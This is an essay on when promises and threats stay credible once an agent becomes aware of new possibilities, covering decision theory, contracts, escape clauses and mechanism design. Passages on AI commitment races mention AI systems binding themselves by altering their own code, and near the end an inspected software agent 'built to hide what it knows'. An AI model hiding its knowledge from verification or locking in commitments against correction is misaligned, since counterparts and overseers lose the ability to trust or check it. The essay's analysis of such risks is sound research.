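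Some promises are still not worth keeping. Gauthier's test is whether the agent now expects to do at least as well by keeping its word as it would have done without giving it. He imagines promising to meet somebody tomorrow, come what may, while forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He calls this promise foolish because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing. An overgenerous promise, however, can pass the test. If he offers $100 for an object that is worth that much to him, and then realizes that the owner would have accepted $50, he should still pay the $100, because he does no worse than he would have without a deal. If he felt free to go back on any offer that later seemed excessive, sellers would be unwise to deal with him.

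Threats that fail to deter tend to fail this test. Gauthier's example is a lane that two neighbours maintain together. One of them plans to stop helping, because he knows that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she must. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have a good lane and more work, which she would prefer, so she has no reason to carry out the threat. A rational agent foresees this and so cannot sincerely make the threat.

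The test also rules out some promises. In another version of the harvest, exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if it turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise would leave him 5 worse off than harvesting alone, so he will break it. His neighbour gets 9 if she does not help him, 10 if both help, and nothing if only she does. In the inequality for promises, c is therefore 9 and B is 10, so she will help only if r is at most 0.1. Here r is 0.2, so she does not help.

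### Objections to the test

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2013) thinks that Gauthier's advice makes the agent give up too much. He considers a country that can make a nuclear attack unlikely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. A leader who refuses to form that intention avoids the small risk of having to retaliate but accepts a near-certain attack. If the aim is for one's life to go as well as possible, making the threat seems better.

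In the 1980s, Gauthier himself held that it is rational to carry out a threat if issuing it offered the best prospects at the time and the agent still thinks it did. He gave up this view because an agent whose threat fails learns that issuing it was not her best course of action, although she had believed it was. He argued that she would be disregarding what she has learned if she carried out the threat.

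Gauthier tried to rescue some threats by treating them as parts of a policy. A firm that always retaliates when rivals cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still do better than a firm that never retaliates. Such a policy could not include what he called an apocalyptic threat, because the agent would lose more by carrying it out than the policy could ever gain. According to Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Gauthier later abandoned the appeal to policies. Joe Mintoff had objected that if the first threat fails, the policy has not yet produced any benefits that could justify carrying out the threat, and may never produce any.

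Finkelstein argues that Gauthier draws the dividing line in the wrong place, and that it should separate plans with risky benefits from plans with certain ones. In her example, Clarence's field is twice the size of Doreen's, so she offers him only a 50% chance of her help in return for his definite help later. They toss a coin and he loses. He now wishes he had not agreed, but he has received the chance he bargained for. Finkelstein thinks that if it is rational to keep an ordinary promise because it belongs to the best plan, it is rational for Clarence to keep this one. A failed threat is similar, because the person who made it got a chance of deterrence. She admits that a sceptic could reverse the argument and conclude that keeping ordinary promises is not rational either.

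Finkelstein's own test for threats is stricter than Gauthier's early view. She compares the benefit of the increased chance of deterrence with the full loss from carrying out the threat, whereas he multiplied that loss by the probability of having to carry it out. In Chicken, Gauthier's early view makes Alice's threat worthwhile when p is below 1/10, which is the same threshold the open-minded Alice uses. On Finkelstein's test, Alice should never make the threat, because the expected gain from deterrence is at most 1 and the full loss from crashing instead of swerving is 9.

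MacIntosh raises a different difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem and which also affects promises. Suppose an agent adopts a cooperative way of deliberating because others will respond to it. Once they have responded, the agent would do better to go back to choosing whatever is best for it now. If it judges ways of deliberating by their usefulness, it will go back, and others can foresee this. MacIntosh proposes that the agent change what it wants before committing, so that it values keeping its word as an end in itself. It would then withdraw only if its new values gave it reason to change them again, or if an assumption behind the commitment proved false, for example if the threat could never have influenced the enemy.

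A clever enemy might exploit that exception. If Alice followed MacIntosh's rule, she might take the predictor's daring as proof that it was crazy and that her threat could never have worked. She would then withdraw the threat, and a normal predictor would foresee this and dare. The exception is safer when a threat only lowers the odds of defiance, because a single act of defiance is then weak evidence that the threat could never have worked.

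Parfit (2001) extended his objection about trustworthiness to threats, arguing that a disposition to fulfil threats could also be in our interests and yet be irrational to act on.

### Gauthier's test and the open-minded one

An open-minded agent and one that follows Gauthier may both change course after a discovery. The open-minded agent decides by comparing policies under its reconstructed prior, ignoring what it has since learned about this particular counterpart, whereas Gauthier's agent uses everything it now knows to compare keeping its word with never having given it.

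Suppose the hitchhiker follows Gauthier and, after an hour in the car, thinks there is a probability t that her driver would have rescued her anyway. If she pays, she ends up with 900. Had she promised nothing, she could have expected 1,000t. She therefore keeps the money if t is above 0.9. The open-minded threshold is also 0.9, but it applies to the weight she should have given unconditional rescuers at the start, not to her present opinion of this driver. A driver who talks about the strangers she has picked up for nothing may therefore lose her reward by raising t. The same talk should not sway an open-minded traveller, unless it introduces her to the idea that some drivers rescue people unconditionally.

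The two tests therefore disagree in both directions:

| What the agent believes | Open-minded agent | Agent following Gauthier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of drivers rescue unconditionally, and this one would not have | Pays | Pays |
| 5% of drivers rescue unconditionally, and this one would have | Pays | Keeps the money |
| 95% of drivers rescue unconditionally, but this one would not have | Keeps the money | Pays |
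| 5% of predictors are crazy, and this one has dared | Dares | Swerves |
| 30% of predictors are crazy, and this one has dared | Swerves | Swerves |

The percentages are weights in the reconstructed prior. In the third row, the open-minded traveller reaches town only if the driver did not foresee her discovery. A driver who did foresee it would have left her in the desert, and she would have to accept that as a drawback of a policy that does better with the other 95%.

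The open-minded test clearly gives threats more credibility than Gauthier's test does. Alice's threat fails Gauthier's test however rare crazy predictors are, because she would lose 10 in a crash but would have lost only 1 had she never made the threat. A counterpart that knew she followed Gauthier would set r at 1. If she were open-minded, the counterpart would have to consider how much weight she would give to crazy predictors, and it might be deterred.

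For promises, neither test is always more dependable, and which one a counterpart prefers may depend on what the agent is likely to learn. The open-minded test does avoid the reversion problem if the agent is updateless, because it evaluates policies from the same starting point before and after the counterpart has acted. Gauthier recognized that people may reasonably change their minds when circumstances or their own values turn out differently, but he left the details for another occasion.

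### Estimating the chance of revision

To estimate r, the counterpart has to judge how often an agent will conceive of things that neither of them can now list. The estimate need not be precise. The supplier only has to know whether r is below 0.4, and because her expected return falls linearly as r rises, she can use an average. If she thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, she can treat it as 0.3 and accept the order.

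An estimate of r can start with the agent's record. Suppose a customer has made 50 similar promises. Something relevant and new occurred to him before 10 of them fell due, and he broke 2 of those 10 and none of the others. He has broken 4% of his promises overall, but 20% of those where he made a discovery. If the new order is in an unfamiliar market, where the supplier expects discoveries to be twice as common, she should use the second figure. She expects a discovery in 40% of cases, so her estimate of r is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

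Records are much less informative about threats than about promises, because an agent has to keep or break every promise that falls due but has to carry out a threat only if someone defies it. A union that has spent ten years threatening strikes without having to call one may be resolute, or its employers may never have tested it. Whether similar unions went on strike when defied is some guide, but employers probably defy the unions they expect to back down, which makes unions in general look weaker than they are.

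Revision thresholds also depend on payoffs, so an agent that has reliably paid debts of 100 for a benefit of 1,000 may not pay 950 for the same benefit. The counterpart would learn more from finding out how the agent weights new hypotheses than from counting kept promises. Macé and colleagues suggest that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate than an open-minded one, which could make the closed-minded policy a more effective commitment even if both would lead to the same acts.

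Economists have also modelled people who know they are unaware of something. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) model a decision maker who assigns a probability to discovering consequences she cannot yet describe. In their example, she chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail. They add a third outcome, "none of the above", which stands for any side effect that nobody has thought of. Three possible outcomes for each medicine make nine states of the world. She can fully describe four of them, and the other five involve something unknown. Her choices among suitable bets show how likely she thinks those five states are and whether the unknown frightens or excites her. Two suppliers with the same estimate of r might therefore still make different decisions.

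Experience can raise or lower these probabilities. Karni and Vierø point out that as explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be discovered, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions and made people feel more ignorant. So a customer who has just had a surprising idea about an order may be more or less likely to have another. The supplier has to judge whether the idea completed the customer's understanding of the deal or made him realize how much he was missing.

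A counterpart can get only part of r from the model. The model can represent the belief that something unforeseen will turn up, but the counterpart must still estimate how likely this is to make the agent break its word. The model also covers only new consequences and leaves the anticipation of new actions to later work, so it would not cover the employer who invents an offer of shares. It also doesn't quite fit Alice, who already knew that crashes were possible but had not conceived of a kind of predictor that would dare when daring led to one. A counterpart could add "none of the above" to its list of the agent's possible opponents and give it a probability, but Karni and Vierø's theory does not determine what that probability should be.

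## Choosing how far a commitment can be reopened

An agent can reopen some of its commitments without reopening all of them. The agent or its designer can penalize reopening, allow it only on certain grounds, or give someone else the power to refuse it. But others can rely on such a limit only if the agent adopts it early, and agents often have a reason to bind themselves before they have thought of many possibilities.

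### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this pressure as a race. His argument concerns consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless giving in would invite too many other threats. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

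Which agent commits "first" can depend on what each knows about the other rather than on clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it knows about when it decides. An agent could therefore lose the race just by working out what its rival will do before making its own commitment. This gives it a reason to commit early even though it would like to think for longer, and Kokotajlo expects agents to commit much sooner than they should as a result.

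The worst outcome occurs when both sides commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they have to share 100 hours on a computer. System A could use all 100 hours, B could use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 117 hours between them, and each regards the other as a bully.

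The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its 2026 research agenda. Two systems could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same, because neither can check the other's commitment immediately. The Center also worries that hasty commitments could prevent the two from later changing how they bargain, even if the change would leave neither worse off.

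Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. Destructive fights over incompatible threats are fairly rare among people, though he thinks AI systems could bind themselves more easily by altering their own code. The argument also depends on others learning of an early commitment and responding to it. An agent that commits early but cannot show this is like Schelling's house buyer when the seller never hears of the bet.

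### Reasons to become closed-minded

An open-minded agent may decide to close itself and follow a known policy from then on. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if at least one of three conditions holds: staying open takes more computation, the agent believes that staying open could lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others treat it differently because it is open, as a normal predictor does with Alice.

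Never reopening a commitment would save an agent thinking, keep others from talking it into changes, and make the commitment more credible to its counterparts, but a narrower restriction might be enough for each purpose. An agent that wants to spend less time thinking could reconsider less often. If Alice is afraid of being talked into things, she could reopen her policy for ideas she has on her own but not for ideas a predictor suggests to her. An agent that wants its counterparts to believe its commitments gains nothing by closing the ones they will never hear about.

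An agent will find it hard to judge whether closure is worthwhile, because it can foresee the benefit but not the harm. Alice can see that a firm threat will make normal predictors swerve, but she has not yet thought of the crazy predictors that would make it backfire. Her own history may be her best evidence. If a tenth of her past commitments turned out badly because of something she had not thought of, she should expect closure to harm her again, even though she can't say how.

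### Learning and holding firm

In the game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her rival does never crashes, but he can manipulate her because her action depends on what she learns. If she drives straight whatever he does, he cannot manipulate her, but she may crash. Every design for a committed agent seems to have to strike some balance between learning and holding firm.

If an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to ignore, her rival can influence that decision by influencing what she learns. She can prevent this only by making the decision independent of what she learns, which means resolving in advance to ignore certain facts even if they turn out to be important.

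Defenders of updatelessness object that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information, which they need not be. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning hurts it only if someone punishes it for knowing things, which would normally hurt the punisher too. The defenders are right that the trade-off concerns acting on information, rather than having it. But the earlier self still had to choose which facts its actions would depend on, and an agent with a poor prior may choose badly. Two agents with different priors may also make different choices that bring them into conflict.

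Unawareness weakens the objection further, because Alice's earlier self had no view about how to respond to crazy predictors. Alice has to form one using her reconstructed prior.

A compromise would be to let an agent act on its own calculations but not on what it observes. It could then think as hard as it liked without giving its rivals a way to influence it. But a new idea often comes from both. Alice observes the predictor's daring, and this starts the reasoning that leads her to think of crazy predictors, so the predictor can still influence her through her own thoughts.

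Greater intelligence may not remove the trade-off either. More intelligent agents can find better ways to agree, but also better ways to take advantage of each other, just as a chess program's copy does not become easier to beat when both improve.

### Rules for reconsidering a plan

Designers of planning agents have long had to decide when an agent should drop an intention. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) define three rules for this. They call the last one "open-minded", but the rule does not concern priors, and an agent that follows it need not be open-minded in the sense used so far.

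| Rule | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved what it intended |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved this, or no longer believes it possible |
| "Open-minded" | it believes it has achieved this, or no longer has it as a goal |

Suppose a borrower intends to repay a bank. Under the blind rule, she keeps trying even after she is ruined. Under the single-minded rule, she stops only if she comes to believe that she cannot pay. Under the third rule, she also stops if she no longer wants to pay. The third rule gives the bank little assurance. The single-minded rule gives it much more, because the bank only has to estimate how likely she is to think repayment impossible. However, a friend who wanted her money might try to persuade her that it was. Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixture, in which the agent may change its ends but does not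 reconsider the means it has committed to.

Their formal model does not allow for unawareness. It represents beliefs by sets of possible worlds and requires the agent to believe every logical truth. But an agent can follow the single-minded rule without the model, by checking whether the plan is still possible after any new idea. Daring is still possible after Alice conceives of crazy predictors, so a single-minded Alice keeps her threat, as a closed-minded one would. Unlike a closed-minded agent, she also knows to give up her plan if it turns out to be impossible.

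*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied how often an agent should stop to reconsider, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, whereas a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast.

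Suppose a plan takes ten steps of one minute each, and each pause to reconsider takes half a minute. A bold agent, which never pauses, needs 10 minutes, and a cautious agent, which pauses after every step, needs 15. If the goal disappears halfway, the bold agent still uses 10 minutes, while the cautious one gives up after 7.5. Caution saves time on average only if the goal disappears halfway on more than two thirds of attempts. If each pause takes only six seconds, the cautious agent needs 11 minutes, or 5.5 if the goal disappears halfway, and caution saves time on average if that happens on more than about 18% of attempts.

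These simulations are relevant to the first reason for closing, that reconsidering takes computation. They provide little evidence about credibility, because the holes in Tileworld appear and vanish regardless of how the agent reconsiders. A normal predictor does respond to how the agent reconsiders, so an agent facing one might do well to be bold even if reconsidering took no computation.

### Paying to leave

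Another design, the levelled commitment contract, fixes a penalty for each party. Either can cancel at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose this in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* for software agents that negotiate on behalf of people or firms. The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which lists future events and specifies what each party must do if they occur. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with such lists: the parties often don't know all the events that could matter, the list becomes unmanageable as events combine, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

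In their main example, a contractor wants a task done and a contractee could do it. The contractor expects an outside offer to do the task at a price between 0 and 100, so waiting would cost him 50 on average. The contractee expects an outside offer between 0 and 110 for her work, which is worth 55 on average. No binding contract can suit both, because he won't pay more than 50 and she won't accept less than 55.

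Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if he leaves and 20 if she does. He leaves if he finds someone who will do the task for less than 22.5, since the new price plus the penalty is then less than 52.5. She must decide first, and she leaves if somebody offers her more than about 87. On average he now pays about 45.8 and she receives about 61.7. Both do better than they would by waiting, although each knows that the other may leave.

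Her threshold of 87 is surprisingly high. An offer of 80 would leave her with 60 after the penalty, which is more than 52.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that he will leave, and then she would collect 30 from him and take the 80 as well. Staying is therefore worth

0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4,

so she stays. This is the problem of strategic breach, in which each party puts off leaving in the hope that the other will leave first. If his own outside offer turns out to be 25, he stays too, since leaving would cost him 55. Had she left, she would have had 60 instead of 52.5, and he would have paid 5 instead of 52.5. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can nevertheless make deals possible that full commitment cannot, and can improve others for both sides.

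They calculate with outside offers whose probabilities both parties know, so they do not show how to set penalties for events that nobody has conceived of. The mechanism itself works just as well for such events, because nobody has to name them. It can even spare the counterpart the task of estimating how likely a discovery is. The supplier who spends 6 on materials for an order worth 10 could accept only if the chance r that her customer would drop his promise was below 0.4. If he must pay her D when he cancels, she accepts as long as

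(1 − r) × 10 + r × D > 6.

A penalty of 3 raises the limit on r to about 0.57. If the penalty is more than 6, she gains whether or not he cancels, so his credibility no longer matters to her. But he has to pay the penalty even if he has an excellent reason for cancelling.

For threats, the union should promise the penalty for backing down to a third party, as Schelling's buyer did. Suppose it instead agrees to pay the employer 2 if it threatens a strike and then backs down. When r is 0.75, the employer can expect 1.5 in compensation, which lowers his average cost of refusing the wage rise from 2.5 to 1. Refusing saves him 2, so the penalty leads him to refuse a rise he would otherwise have granted.

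Paid to a third party, an exit price raises the agent's revision threshold directly. If Alice must pay k whenever she gives way after threatening to dare, giving way is worth −1 − k and always daring is still worth −10p. She gives way only when

p > (1 + k)/10.

A penalty of 2 raises her threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, and with a penalty of 9 she will never give way, whatever weight she gives to crazy predictors. She can choose any degree of openness between these, but must choose before she knows what she will discover. Governments face a similar choice when they promise to hold an exchange rate. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) notes that abandoning a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, and that this is a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones.

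### Escape clauses

An escape clause suspends a commitment only in extraordinary circumstances. Economists have studied escape clauses mainly in monetary policy. A government wants the public to expect low inflation, but once employers and workers have agreed on wages, it is tempted to stimulate employment by letting prices rise. The public foresees this, so wages and prices rise anyway. A strict rule against inflation removes the temptation, but it also prevents the government from responding to a severe recession.

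In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 solution, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override him at some loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 5. If a shock makes the banker's policy worse by 3, the government leaves him alone. If a shock makes it worse by 12, he knows the government would otherwise step in, so he relaxes the policy until the remaining harm is no more than 5. The government therefore never has to use its power, as Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*. Because the banker gives way only to large shocks, people can rely on low inflation in most years.

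The shocks in this model differ only in size. Lohmann later considered what she calls deep uncertainty, where unforeseen events occur and economists' models turn out to be wrong, so nobody can specify in advance when the commitment should lapse. She argues that much depends on who will punish a government for breaking its commitment. Voters can inflict a heavy punishment, but they can't follow complicated excuses. When unification led Germany to a monetary policy that did not suit France, the French government might have been justified in unpegging the franc from the mark, but its voters were unlikely to see why. Specialists are better at recognizing a good excuse. Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained itself to an expert audience and kept its reputation.

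This part of her account applies well to awareness growth because the audience judges an excuse only after hearing it, and so needs no list of acceptable excuses in advance. However, a central bank's critics can observe the same economy as the bank, whereas they may find it much harder to judge whether someone has had a new idea.

### Pretended discoveries

An escape clause is useful only to the extent that the parties can tell when it applies. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, point out that British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and that people are unlikely to agree on which circumstances qualify. An opportunistic government could therefore invoke the clause when it merely wanted an economic boom.

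A clause that let an agent reconsider after a discovery would be even easier to abuse. A supplier can check a customer's claim that a flood has destroyed his warehouse. But if the customer claims to have thought of something new, he can show that he has the idea now by describing it, but he can't prove that he lacked it when he made his promise. He might also exaggerate the importance of a real discovery.

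Pretence can easily destroy a promise that honest revision would leave intact. The supplier estimated a probability of 0.08 that a genuine discovery would make her customer break his word. Suppose that, when he has no such reason, there is a 40% chance that he will invent one. Then r is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.4 ≈ 0.45,

and she should refuse the order, since her limit was 0.4.

An exit penalty deals with this without anyone finding out what the customer really thought. With a penalty of 3, she can accept the order when r is 0.45, even if the penalty does not stop him from pretending. But honest customers pay the same penalty as liars, and a customer who would gain more than the penalty by leaving will still leave.

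An outside judge could excuse the honest ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of genuine claims and 20% of false ones, and makes the customer pay in full whenever he rejects a claim. Then r falls to

0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15.

So even a judge who is often fooled can save the deal, as long as he can enforce payment. He must also be independent, since a judge the customer can bribe is no better than the third person who could release Schelling's buyer from his bet. When the judge excuses a customer, the supplier loses what she spent on materials, and she may want a higher price for that risk.

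If the agent is software, its counterpart might inspect its reasoning. For example, the two could save a copy of the agent when it makes its promise. If the agent later claims to have just thought of drivers who rescue everyone, the counterpart could ask the copy to list all the kinds of driver it can think of. The question must not mention the new kind, because that would give the copy the idea. If the copy lists such drivers, the agent's claim was false. If it doesn't, the agent may be honest, or it may have been built to hide what it knows.

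The counterpart may also need to know what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that some proposals for cooperation between AI systems require each system to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. A log of the agent's actual reasoning would not be enough to verify this. Inspection helps a traveller who really would pay, but not an open-minded Alice, who does better when predictors misread her.

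Mihov and Sibert's own remedy is a committee of two central bankers with overlapping terms and no escape clause. Some bankers always vote for zero inflation, and others would like to surprise the public with more. Because nobody else knows which kind a new member is, one who favours inflation has a reason to vote against it at first, so that people expect less of it later. He gives up this advantage only when a shock is large. The committee therefore responds mostly to large shocks, without the government having a power to intervene that it could abuse. An agent that expects to make many more promises has a similar reason to save its revisions for important discoveries. But everyone in the model can see how large a shock is, whereas the agent may be the only one who knows how important its discovery was.

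Withdrawn threats raise a different problem, because the threatened party is glad to accept any excuse. An employer whose workers call off a threatened strike will not complain to a judge that the workers invented their reasons. Employers the union threatens later have an interest in whether those reasons were true, but they may know little about the case.

### Giving way to incompatible demands

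An obvious use for an escape clause is to prevent the disaster at the end of a commitment race. Two systems that each intend to demand 60% of a resource could each add that they will withdraw the demand on discovering that the other has made an incompatible one. If one system has such a clause and the other does not, the first falls back to 40% and they avoid a fight. If both have it, suppose they negotiate and end up with 50% each. The first system then gets the following shares:

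| | Second system can withdraw | Second system cannot |
|---|---|---|
| First system can withdraw | 50% | 40% |
| First system cannot | 60% | 0% |

This is the game of Chicken again. A system that knows its counterpart will withdraw its demand does best by making a demand it cannot withdraw, so a clause meant for accidental clashes encourages deliberate ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds the same weakness in a published method in which an agent unconditionally offers its counterpart a fallback outcome. The Center considers offers that apply only if the counterpart does not bargain harder against agents that make them, but to apply that condition, an agent has to know how its counterpart would have bargained if the agent had not made such an offer.

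A waiting period could resolve accidental clashes without anyone having to judge motives. Suppose both systems must enter their commitments in a shared register, and a commitment becomes binding only after a delay. During the delay, the systems have time to notice a conflict that neither had foreseen, and the one that registered second may say that it will withdraw if the first does not. They would still race to register first, but the loser would get 40% instead of a fight. The arrangement fails if either system can bind itself elsewhere, so it needs a register that everyone has reason to use.

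An agent can also, on its own, make exploitation unprofitable by giving way only some of the time. Suppose its counterpart could have had 50% by making a compatible demand. If the counterpart demands 60% instead and the agent gives way with probability w, the counterpart can expect 60w%, which is less than 50% when w is below 5/6. An agent that gives way 80% of the time leaves a deliberate exploiter with 48% on average. If the counterpart has bound itself to 60% by accident, they fight only one time in five instead of every time.

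The agent should give way less often to larger demands. For a demand of 80%, the probability of giving way, w, has to be below 5/8. The agent can follow this rule without a list of possible demands, but it has to work out what each demand would give the counterpart. If the counterpart demands something the agent had never thought of, such as a veto over how the agent uses its share, the agent must first decide how large a share that veto is worth to the counterpart.

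## Promising a property of the outcome instead of an action

The union's commitment to strike unless wages rose by a stated amount covered even the unforeseen offer of shares, because it depended only on wages. An agent can promise that an outcome will have a certain property, whatever possibilities come to light, without saying what it will do in each case. For example, if two neighbours agree to share all income from a field, their agreement covers any oil beneath it, which an agreement to share "the harvest" would not.

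A promise about a property of the outcome already covers possibilities the agent becomes aware of later, so a new possibility is not in itself a reason to reopen the promise. But others may still doubt that the agent will do what the promise requires in a case that neither side has imagined.

### A planner who cannot list the cases

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a result the designer wants. The designer normally announces in advance which outcome will follow from each possible set of reports by the participants, but she cannot do this if they may report things she has never thought of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives the example of an engineer at Lockheed who in 1975 came across a Soviet mathematician's method for calculating how strongly a surface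 reflects radar. The method led to the company's first stealth aircraft. An official drafting the rules for a military contract could not have specified what to do with a design based on mathematics she had never heard of.

Pram and Schipper have the planner promise an efficient outcome instead of a particular action. They call an outcome efficient if no other has a higher total monetary value to the participants, given everything that any of them has become aware of by the end. The planner doesn't need to know beforehand which outcome will be efficient. Once the reports are in, a court could add up the values and check whether she kept her promise.

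To illustrate the procedure with the paper's figures, suppose a buyer wants a building worth 100 to her, and two builders could put it up. The first has thought only of drainage and foundations, and the second only of foundations and removing an old bomb from the site. Each reports the costs he is aware of. A mediator then pools their awareness by telling both builders about every item either has mentioned, and each adds his cost for the item he had missed.

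| | First report | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| First builder | Drainage 23, foundations 41. Total 64 | Adds bomb removal 16. Total 80 |
| Second builder | Foundations 38, bomb removal 29. Total 67 | Adds drainage 19. Total 86 |

The builders may elaborate on their earlier reports but may not contradict them. If they mention anything further in their new reports, the mediator passes it on and the builders elaborate again. The process ends when nobody has anything to add, which takes at most three rounds if everyone is truthful. The planner must then choose the efficient outcome, which is to hire the first builder. This creates a value of 100 − 80 = 20, while hiring the second creates 14 and building nothing creates 0. If she hired the second, anyone with the reports could show that she had broken her promise.

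Pooling may have saved the contract, even though it did not change which builder was cheaper. In an ordinary auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, the first builder would have won at a price of 67 and then discovered that the work cost him 80, which would have given him a strong reason to abandon it.

### Rewarding people for what they reveal

Participants may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. Pram and Schipper show this with two bidders and a single object. Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for a plot of land, and only Ann has thought of drilling there for hot water. The plot is worth 2 to her. Ben, who owns greenhouses, thinks it is worth 1 to him, but he would value it at 3 if he thought of the hot water.

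In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, Ann bids 2, Ben bids 1, and Ann gets the plot for 1. This outcome is inefficient because Ben could make better use of the plot. But if Ann told him about the hot water, he would bid 3 and win, and her gain would fall from 1 to 0. So she keeps quiet, and with only one round of bids, nobody else has an opportunity to tell him.

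Pram and Schipper's mechanism changes what people pay. It starts from a well-known scheme, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, in which each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Let x be the chosen outcome, x₋ᵢ the outcome that would be best for everyone except participant i, and vⱼ(x) the value of x to participant j. Participant i then receives

Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x₋ᵢ) + aᵢ.

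The participant's own value for x plus the first sum is the total value of x to everybody. She can't change the second sum by misreporting her values. So if we leave aᵢ aside for now, she does best when the planner maximizes total value, and she has no reason to lie.

That argument fails if she can change what the others are aware of. Once Ann mentions the hot water, the plot's value to Ben rises from 1 to 3, which increases the second sum. Her gain falls from 2 − 1 = 1 to 3 − 3 = 0, as it did in the auction.

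The term aᵢ compensates Ann. If one participant alone is the first to reach the final level of awareness, she receives the most she could have lost by doing so, and the others split the cost equally. Here the reward is 1. Ben gets the plot, pays 2 for it and gives Ann another 1, which leaves her as well off as if she had kept quiet.

A high reward does not tempt people to claim awareness they lack, because they can hide an idea but cannot report one they have never had. But they could mention irrelevant ideas to collect the reward, so Pram and Schipper also describe a version that ignores such ideas when calculating payments.

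They prove that with these payments, whatever the others do, truthful reporting is always a best choice as far as a participant can tell at the time. She cannot choose a complete strategy at the outset because she doesn't yet know what she will become aware of. The proof also assumes that people immediately know what a new possibility is worth to them, but Ben might need a geological survey first.

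The outcome is efficient given the participants' pooled awareness, which may still be incomplete. If neither builder had thought of the bomb, the planner could have built on top of it and still kept her promise.

### Deficits and regrets

The planner must also be able to pay what the mechanism requires. If the mechanism could run a larger deficit than she had anticipated, participants might doubt that she would make the payments, and might stop reporting truthfully. Under the formula above, each participant either pays something or breaks even, apart from the rewards, because the others by definition do at least as well under x₋ᵢ as under x. The rewards are transfers from some participants to another, so they add up to zero. The planner therefore never runs a deficit, whatever comes to light, and Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies do not excuse one.

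The participants bear the cost instead. Ben joined believing that, at worst, he would go home with nothing. He ended up paying 3 for a plot worth 3 to him. If the hot water had raised the plot's value to him to only 1.5, Ann would have got the plot, and he would still have owed her 1 for telling him about the water.

Pram and Schipper prove that if no outcome has a negative value for anyone, no participant can foresee a result that would leave her worse off than staying away. This guarantee does not cover results she cannot foresee. Someone who suspects that others are aware of more than she is may refuse to take part, and someone who joins without suspecting it may later want to leave. The planner's promise is therefore of little use unless the participants have also committed themselves. Pram and Schipper compare them to soldiers, who also sign up for experiences they cannot anticipate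 and who have often been executed for deserting.

When a buyer is choosing between suppliers, making her pay the rewards removes this regret. In the building example, the first builder gets the contract at the second builder's price of 86 and makes a profit of 6. Neither builder receives a reward, because neither had thought of all three items alone. No builder can lose by taking part, even if he suspects that his rivals know more.

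The buyer now carries the risk, because she balances the budget by covering whatever the rules require and can't tell in advance how much that will be. The auction always awards the contract to the lowest bidder, so if the pooled costs had been 110 and 120, she would have owed 120 for a building worth 100. Builders who foresee this might doubt that she would go through with it.

### A share of whatever is produced

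Some properties are much easier to check than efficiency. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who hires an agent and can see what he produces but not what he does. The agent knows all his options, while the principal knows only some of them. She realizes there may be others but has no view about what they are or how likely they are.

Suppose she promises him a fixed share α of whatever he produces. She knows of one action that would cost him c and produce an output of y on average, so he can be sure of αy − c. If he chooses another action, it must leave him at least that much after costs. His pay must therefore be at least αy − c as well. For each unit that he is paid, she keeps (1 − α)/α, so her average profit is at least

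(1 − α)/α × (αy − c).

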